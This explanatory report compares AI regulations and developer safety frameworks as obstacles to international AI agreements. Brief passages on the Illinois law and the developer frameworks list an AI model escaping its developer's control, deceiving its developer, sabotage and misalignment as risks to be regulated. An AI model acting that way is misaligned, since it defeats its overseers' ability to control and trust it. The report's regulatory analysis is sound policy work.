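# Different starting rules as an obstacle to international AI safety agreements

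## What are starting rules, and what would a common regime be?

An international AI safety agreement commits governments, and sometimes the companies that build AI systems, to shared duties meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Those risks range from the use of models in cyberattacks to the loss of human control over autonomous systems. The parties already have their own rules when they start negotiating. Governments have statutes and regulators, and the larger developers have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The starting gap is the difference between the parties' rules on the day negotiation begins. A common regime is one in which all parties apply the same rules, or rules they accept as equivalent.

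### Licences, compute reports and safety duties

Licensing is a duty to obtain official permission before training or releasing a model. According to *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a licensing system treats an activity as unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise. *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes licensing, which determines who may carry out an activity, from mandatory standards, which determine how a company must carry it out. A government can require a licence for development, deployment or both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes deployment licences as closer to the practice in other high-risk industries, but adds that someone could steal or leak a model before its release, which is a reason to license development too.

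Compute reporting is a duty to tell a regulator or the public about a model because of the amount of computation that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the training process, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

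Safety obligations are steps a developer must take to make a model less dangerous, such as testing it for harmful capabilities, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents. They can overlap with licensing, because a government can make them conditions of the licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites such a proposal by US Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which tied licences to risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

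A compute-based rule has a trigger and a duty. Lawmakers can set them separately, so comparing only the triggers can miss differences between rules. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, since compute is a crude proxy for risk. Regulators would then choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act set a lower threshold and imposed more extensive duties than the US executive order of the time, which has since been rescinded.

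### One model under two sets of rules

In a hypothetical example, State A requires a licence before the release of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. State B requires only a published report, and only above 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, roughly what 16,000 A100 processors would perform in ten weeks at full speed.

In State A, the developer must apply, supply the evidence the regulator asks for, and wait. The regulator can refuse. In State B, the model falls below the threshold, so the developer has no duty and can release it the same day.

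Suppose State B now lowers its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, matching State A's. The developer must then publish a report in State B, but may release the model there however alarming the report is. State A's regulator can still forbid release. However, a developer can get a licence from State A without telling the public anything, because the application can stay confidential between the company and the regulator.

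| Rule | Model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| State A: licence above 10^25 | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| State B: published report above 10^26 | No duty | Must publish a report |
| State B with its threshold at 10^25 | Must publish a report | Must publish a report |
| State A with its threshold at 10^26 | No duty | Needs permission |

Raising State A's threshold to 10^26 would not reconcile the two laws either. Both would then exempt the smaller model, but they would still treat the larger one differently. The two states would have to agree on whether officials should be able to veto a release and what the public is entitled to know, and changing the threshold settles neither question.

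### Why the rules differ

Some gaps between starting rules come from different aims. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, contrast Western frameworks that emphasize individual rights with Chinese regulations that align AI development with national security and government values. They also describe a US federal policy centred on keeping American dominance in AI. Parties can also agree on a measure for different reasons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that one signatory to a treaty limiting AI development may fear human extinction, another military instability and a third unemployment. They could later disagree about when to lift the limit.

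Other gaps arise where governments share an aim but pursue it through different institutions. In the US, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, before putting identical questions to ten or more persons. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing agency would need a new approval each time it updated its safety requirements, and considers this delay unacceptable in such a fast-moving field. In the EU, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), does not need full parliamentary approval. Two governments could therefore want the same rule, updated every year, but be unable to deliver it at the same speed.

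Some governments have no institution for handling reports of AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without such arrangements may have no objection to a common reporting duty but still have nobody to receive the reports.

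The remaining gaps come from definitions and units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states thresholds for models in operations per second, which is a unit of speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses operations per second for the capacity of a computing cluster (typically 10^20) and total operations for a training run (typically 10^25). A cluster of that capacity would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A treaty that used the wrong unit would regulate the speed of hardware instead of the size of a training run, or the reverse.

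Even with the right unit, states can count differently. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests including the computation that developers use to improve a model after its main training run, for instance through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. If a developer uses 9×10^24 FLOP on the main run and another 14% on fine-tuning, the total is just over 10^25 by the EU's method but stays at 9×10^24 by theirs. They give 14% as the highest share they knew of in 2024, apart from one small robotics model, and about 1% as usual. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, widens the difference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. If the smaller model used 4×10^24 FLOP and the larger one 2×10^25, the smaller model would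 count as 2.4×10^25 and need a licence in State A, which it would not need if only its own compute counted.

Engineers can settle much of this last group by agreeing on a unit, a counting method and a format for results, which each government can then write into its own law. The World Internet Conference report notes that the same model can receive different verdicts under different risk classifications, benchmarks and adversarial tests, and it proposes that countries begin by discussing their methods and running joint evaluations. It also suggests common fields for incident reports, such as the system involved and the severity of the harm.

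Engineers can settle only so much, though, because a definition also decides who falls under the law. Heim and Koessler defend the narrower count partly because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would burden many more companies. They also report that improvements after the main run can raise a model's capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A government that cares most about capability and one that cares most about the burden on small firms could accept the same figures and still choose different counts. Resolving institutional differences usually takes legislation, money or staff as well as technical help, and resolving a dispute over aims takes a political bargain.

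### Harmonization, unification and mutual recognition

Harmonization makes different rules more alike, though not necessarily identical, while unification replaces them with a single rule. Crettez, Deffains and Musy (2014), in *Convergence of Legal Rules*, describe harmonization as the less demanding of the two and note that governments often use it as a step towards unification. Under mutual recognition, each party keeps its own law but accepts the other's tests, certificates or approvals.

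For States A and B, harmonization might mean that State B starts requiring developers to notify its regulator two months before release, while State A promises to decide on licences within two months. Their laws would be closer, but only State A could refuse permission. Unification would give both states the same law, whether or not it required a licence. Finke's scenario is a case of unification in this sense, since the NATO countries and China would all accept the same upper limit on the compute used to train a model.

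Under mutual recognition, State A's regulator might accept safety tests from a laboratory in State B as evidence in a licence application. The developer would not have to repeat the tests, and State A could still refuse the licence. Recognition produces a common regime only if it covers the rules in dispute, for example if State A agreed to treat State B's published report as equivalent to a licence. Shared evidence is easier to accept than that kind of equivalence. Faveri and colleagues favour this looser approach, in which governments refer to the same international standards in their domestic rules without making the rules uniform.

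Each route has two kinds of cost. Adjustment cost is what a party pays to change its own rules, including new laws, agencies and compliance systems. Coordination cost is what the parties pay to negotiate and run the agreement. Crettez and colleagues argue that coordination may cost no more under a single rule than under harmonization, which leaves more alternatives to negotiate and more local variations to monitor. They also acknowledge that drafting one rule to satisfy everybody can take longer than agreeing on general principles. They use these arguments to set up an economic model and have not measured either cost.

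Unification also requires governments to give up more freedom to change course. Finke expects this to matter more for AI than for most treaty subjects, because governments' views of its risks and benefits are likely to change faster. A state that accepts a limit today will want a plausible way to get out of it later.

### From mandate to domestic law

A common regime between governments is usually a treaty. Each government first gives its negotiators a mandate, which sets out what they may discuss and what they should seek. Within that mandate, the negotiators have delegated authority, the power to make commitments on behalf of a government or company. They agree on a text, and a representative signs it. The state then ratifies the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Domestic implementation, in which legislators and regulators put the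 promises into effect, happens alongside ratification or after it.

The EU's path into the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights shows these steps in practice. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. The EU's member governments authorized negotiations on the Union's behalf on 21 November 2022, in Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). The Commission's draft of the decision named the Commission as negotiator, put its instructions in an annex and required it to consult a special committee, according to EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022). The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament later approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила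 для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian legal news report. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, three and a half years after authorizing negotiations.

A negotiator's delegated authority normally runs from mandate to signature. UNIDO's *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010), a UN agency's copy of the 1969 treaty on how states make treaties, calls the document that designates a state's representative "full powers". Under Article 12, in the text published by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organization, signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree to it. If a treaty requires ratification, someone other than the negotiator decides whether the state will be bound. Britain, for instance, can ratify the AI convention only after the government lays it before Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework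 Convention* explains. Before ratification, signature still obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and LexBlog says it takes effect about three months after that. It was still not in force in September 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian press report on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay. Domestic approval is slow, and governments may be wary of a treaty body that could narrow their freedom to regulate. The report also suggests that the EU ratified first because it already had its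 AI Act and could implement most of the convention through it. A starting rule can therefore make an agreement easier to join as well as harder.

### Three effects of a starting gap

A gap between states' starting rules can make an agreement harder to reach, weaken its content or prevent it. States A and B might adopt a common licence, but only after six years of talks and the creation of a new agency in State B. They might instead sign quickly but promise only that developers will publish reports, which leaves out the control that State A thought most important. If State A insists on a veto and State B rejects any agreement that includes one, they will sign nothing. Negotiators can often exchange one of these results for another, usually by dropping the most difficult provision, so a signed text is poor evidence that the gap did no harm.

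The AI convention shows how hard it is to attribute such results to a gap in starting rules. According to the Council of Europe, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness, and The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the option a "get-out clause". One would expect such flexible wording from parties with different starting rules, but also from governments that did not want to bind their companies, whatever their existing law. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's scope to the setting in which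 states negotiated it, which is a broader explanation than a difference in rules.

Calling a gap in starting rules an obstacle means claiming that the same parties, with the same interests and the same fear of AI risks, would have reached an agreement more easily, reached a stronger one, or reached one at all if their existing rules had been closer together.

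## How far apart are governments' rules now?

As of December 2026, only China among eight major jurisdictions requires developers, in practice, to get official clearance before offering a general-purpose model to the public. The EU lets developers release a model first but can later require them to withdraw it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, and South Korea requires them to manage risks and send the results to a ministry. The US federal government and the UK rely on voluntary cooperation.

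The table includes the New York and Illinois laws, although neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. Most of its entries for the three states follow Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Permission before release | Trigger | What is reported, and to whom | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
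|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Crossing the threshold and serious incidents, to the Commission | "Without undue delay" | Not required, but the Commission can appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| US federal government | No | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Optional early access for federal agencies | None | None | None | June 2026 |
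| California | No | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Not required | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York | No | Same as California | Safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to a state office | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
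| Illinois | No, but large developers must file a statement | Same as California | Safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| China | Yes, in practice | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the Cyberspace Administration | No fixed period in the 2023 measures | Not required | Set by other laws; regulators can suspend a service | August 2023 |
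| South Korea | No | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions, with separate duties for high-impact uses | Results of risk management, to the science ministry | No fixed period | Not required | 30 million won | January 2026 |
| UK | No | None | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | None | None | None | No frontier AI statute |

### The EU's powers after release

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until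 August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the provider. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it.

In the earlier example, State A could forbid a release while State B could only demand a report. The EU falls between them, because a developer needs no permission to enter the European market but the European Commission can force it to leave. That power is weaker when the developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The Commission can stop the developer from distributing the weights but cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

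The EU's maximum fines are also much larger. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million. The highest penalty in Illinois is $3 million for each repeat violation, and South Korea's is roughly $20,000. If these governments adopted identical duties but kept their present penalties, the company would have far more reason to comply in the EU than in South Korea.

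### Three state laws and a voluntary federal framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was the first of three state laws that share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The others are New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended before it took effect, and Illinois' SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

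The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an example of the template. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These kinds include help with biological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. From 2028, a large developer must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The law's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing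 to.

Some risks may arise before a company releases a model, for example when it uses the model to write its own software. Illinois therefore requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

Illinois is also the first US state to require an independent audit. Large developers must hire a third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have little experience of formal audits.

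One provision in Illinois resembles licensing. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. However, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Two other California bills deal with outside checks. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for them. Certification under SB 813 was voluntary, and AB 1405 did not require developers to hire auditors, so neither proposal included an audit requirement like the one Illinois has adopted.

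The federal government has no comparable law. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

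The United States requires permission for some exports of advanced AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. These rules give the federal government some control over who can obtain hardware, but they do not require an American company to get approval before releasing a model at home.

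Recent federal action has not produced a binding safety rule for developers. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 added company promises but no statutory duties. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force. Its charter includes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report is due within 120 days.

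The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. The leading House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would apply above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, outlined a change to it on 19 November. The original text would have stopped states from adding new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised plan would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force, presumably including Illinois' audit requirement.

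Neither version was law at the start of December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that the states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. A foreign government that wants an agreement with the US therefore has to negotiate with the federal government, even though it has no binding safety rules for frontier developers and most of the relevant law is state law.

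### China, South Korea and the UK

China's rules depend on how a model is used. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Although the measures call this a filing, in practice officials review the material and providers wait for its acceptance before launching publicly, so the procedure works much like licensing.

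The Chinese assessment mainly covers what the service produces, including prohibited political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The Illinois law addresses the risks of mass casualties and loss of control. A chatbot could pass one review and fail the other, so a Chinese clearance would be poor evidence of compliance in Illinois even if both governments trusted each other's officials. The Chinese measures also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer could use a very powerful model internally without triggering them, whereas Illinois would require regular risk summaries if its law covered the developer and the model.

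South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act also regulates models of any size used in high-impact areas such as health care, energy and loan decisions. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

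The UK has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The institute has technical staff and experience with unreleased models that many governments with stricter laws would like to have, but it has no legal power to insist on access.

### What the thresholds count

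The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the cumulative compute used for training. The Act's preamble counts both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models. The three US states also count fine-tuning. The Illinois definition includes compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and Latham & Watkins describe the California and New York definitions as materially identical. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, now accounts for a large part of some companies' training.

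Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for the main training run and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model falls under all three state laws. If the developer had instead used the 3×10^25 FLOP to generate synthetic data, the EU would still count that compute. The Illinois definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total was only 8×10^25.

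Governments could also disagree about which company is responsible for a modified model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Illinois's definition has no such threshold. Its text could be read either way on whether a small firm that fine-tunes a very large model has itself trained a frontier model. The compute count includes the original training run, but the definition of a developer refers to the compute that a person uses.

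The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

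The three US states apply the compute threshold more mechanically. Whether a developer has any duties under these laws depends on whether its model exceeds the threshold, regardless of how safe or dangerous the model is. Revenue then determines how many duties apply. A company with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but would not need a frontier safety framework or an audit. In the EU, the company's revenue would not affect whether its model counted as a systemic risk.

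South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in a decree under the AI Basic Act. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks with a broad effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry can therefore exempt a model above the threshold if it doesn't meet the other conditions, but because the compute requirement also applies, the ministry has less room than the European Commission to include a model below it.

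Under the US federal framework, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Measuring capability directly avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy for risk. But the benchmark's secrecy is a problem for an international agreement, because another government could not copy the test or check its results unless Washington shared them.

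Governments that use compute thresholds depend heavily on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the UK, and the US under an earlier executive order had established no independent technical way to check these reports or detect undisclosed training runs.

### Are the thresholds all around 10^26?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield argues that governments had already begun to harmonize their rules. He writes that compute thresholds "have all been set at a similar level, around 10^26 FLOP". If he were right, negotiators would have one fewer difference to resolve.

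Belfield's claim was too strong when he made it. The EU had already adopted a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure he gives. Executive Order 14110, the American measure then in force, used his figure of 10^26 for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. His other examples were a draft Chinese law and the work of the UK's institute, neither of which set a binding threshold.

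Since then, the US has revoked the executive order, but more governments have adopted the 10^26 threshold. Of the five jurisdictions in the table that have a compute threshold, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26, and only the EU does not. China, the UK and the US federal government have no general compute threshold that triggers safety duties for developers. Belfield's claim now describes some American states and South Korea fairly well, but not the governments whose agreement would matter most to an international treaty.

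The effect of the EU's lower threshold depends on the developer. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a company at the frontier would soon cross both thresholds. A company further behind could stay between them for longer. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship model, used 2×10^25 FLOP of training compute. A new model of that size would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall below the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea.

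The Commission could remove the numerical difference by delegated act, and Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari. The EU would then no longer automatically presume that a model of GPT-4's size poses systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as such. As with States A and B, powers and fines would still differ even if the numbers matched.

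### What it would take to close each gap

Differences in numerical thresholds are usually the easiest to close. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, though the European Parliament or the member governments can object, and South Korea can amend its decree. The American states have written 10^26 into statutes, so each legislature would have to change its own law. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would therefore take one legal act, while lowering the others to 10^25 would take at least three statutes and a decree. But the higher threshold would cover fewer models, and a government worried about smaller but capable systems might reasonably refuse it.

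Reporting forms would take somewhat more work to align. Illinois asks for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and another government could easily add these to its own form. Aligning deadlines means choosing among California's 15 days, the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and the EU's more flexible wording. This would take legislation in some places but no new expertise.

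The definition of an incident is harder to align than the form. If a model acting without supervision carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $200 million of equipment and injured nobody, the attack could be a reportable incident in the EU because of the serious harm to property. In Illinois, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to report the attack only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even the theft of a model's weights is reportable in Illinois only if it results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. A common form would not help regulators learn about events that one government does not require companies to report.

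Governments would also need permission to share the reports they receive. The Illinois General Assembly exempted incident reports from public disclosure and allowed officials to pass them to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it did not list foreign regulators. Illinois could perhaps share reports through the federal government, but it might have to amend the law to exchange them directly with the EU or South Korea.

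The widest gaps concern legal powers. The UK and the US federal government would need legislation before they could impose the EU's duties and fines on frontier developers. An executive order can organize voluntary testing, but the next president can revoke it, as happened to Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Licensing would require further legal changes, because California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and the EU would all need a power to forbid a release in advance. China already has something close to that power, but would have to extend it to other risks and to internal use for the common regime to cover the dangers that concern Illinois.

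A government can sometimes avoid needing a new legal power by accepting another government's rules as equivalent. Illinois already allows this, but only for federal measures. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules on incident reporting and audits and that deals with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with Illinois law to that extent. Extending the procedure to European or Korean rules would require an amendment. It would also be difficult under present law because neither place requires annual audits.

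Creating a new agency takes the most resources, since it needs staff and money as well as legal authority. Most of these jurisdictions could use existing bodies for incident reporting. Illinois assigned the work to its emergency management agency and charges large developers for it, and the UK could give reporting functions to its AI Security Institute. But licensing would require officials to judge safety evidence before every covered release and defend their refusals. Illinois has left its annual compliance checks to private auditors, who may be scarce. If negotiators chose a common licence, several governments would have to build a regulator or greatly expand an existing one before they could carry out the agreement.

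## How far apart are developers' own commitments?

American state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide much of its content, so two companies can comply with the same law while making very different promises. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models and investigates incidents, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

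The table compares three of these policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's version dates from April 2025 and may change, because the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

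| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Capability levels | Four thresholds | High and Critical | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
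| Safeguards | Current protections against weapons misuse, plus published risk reports and safety goals | Before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Protection against theft, and a safety case before outside release |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
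| Outside review | Compulsory for some reports on the most capable models | Consultation with outside experts | Where "required or appropriate" |
| When the company holds a model back | Firm promises depend on what rivals do | Until it has sufficiently reduced the risk | Until it judges the remaining risk acceptable |

All three companies keep the final decision for themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google devotes a single paragraph to governance, which the independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Anthropic gives more detail. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must get an outside review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves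 out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments are most alike on automated research. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind has a level for models that can do the work of any of its teams improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team. A system that replaced every researcher at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not reach Google DeepMind's.

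### OpenAI's two cyber levels and their nearest equivalents

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

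Google DeepMind has only one critical cyber level. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help to increase the expected harm from high-impact attacks "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind recommends protecting the weights of such a model against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require safeguards against misuse when the model is used internally or developed further.

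Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The nearest provision is in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and other risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but Anthropic published the framework to comply with California's SB 53, which makes developers answerable for their published frameworks and provides for fines.

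A model that made skilled hackers ten times faster but could not complete an attack alone might reach Google DeepMind's level while staying below OpenAI's High. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that a model could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. Conversely, OpenAI could rate a model High because it automated the search for software flaws, while Google DeepMind might conclude that defenders would fix the flaws quickly enough to prevent severe harm.

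Suppose a treaty required special safeguards during training for any model at OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level. If negotiators treated Google DeepMind's single level as equivalent to Critical, the company might have to restrict the training of models that OpenAI would rate only High. If they treated it as equivalent to High, Google DeepMind would have no level at which the training rule applied. Negotiators would have to look outside Anthropic's main safety policy for an equivalent. The treaty would therefore need its own test, list of duties and definition of the capability.

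The labels are also a poor guide to whether a company will release a model. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was Critical, though it had rated earlier systems High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with limits on its cyber capabilities. A foreign official who assumed that "Critical" meant "too dangerous to release" would have misread the framework.

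### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main commitment did not depend on what other companies did. The company promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

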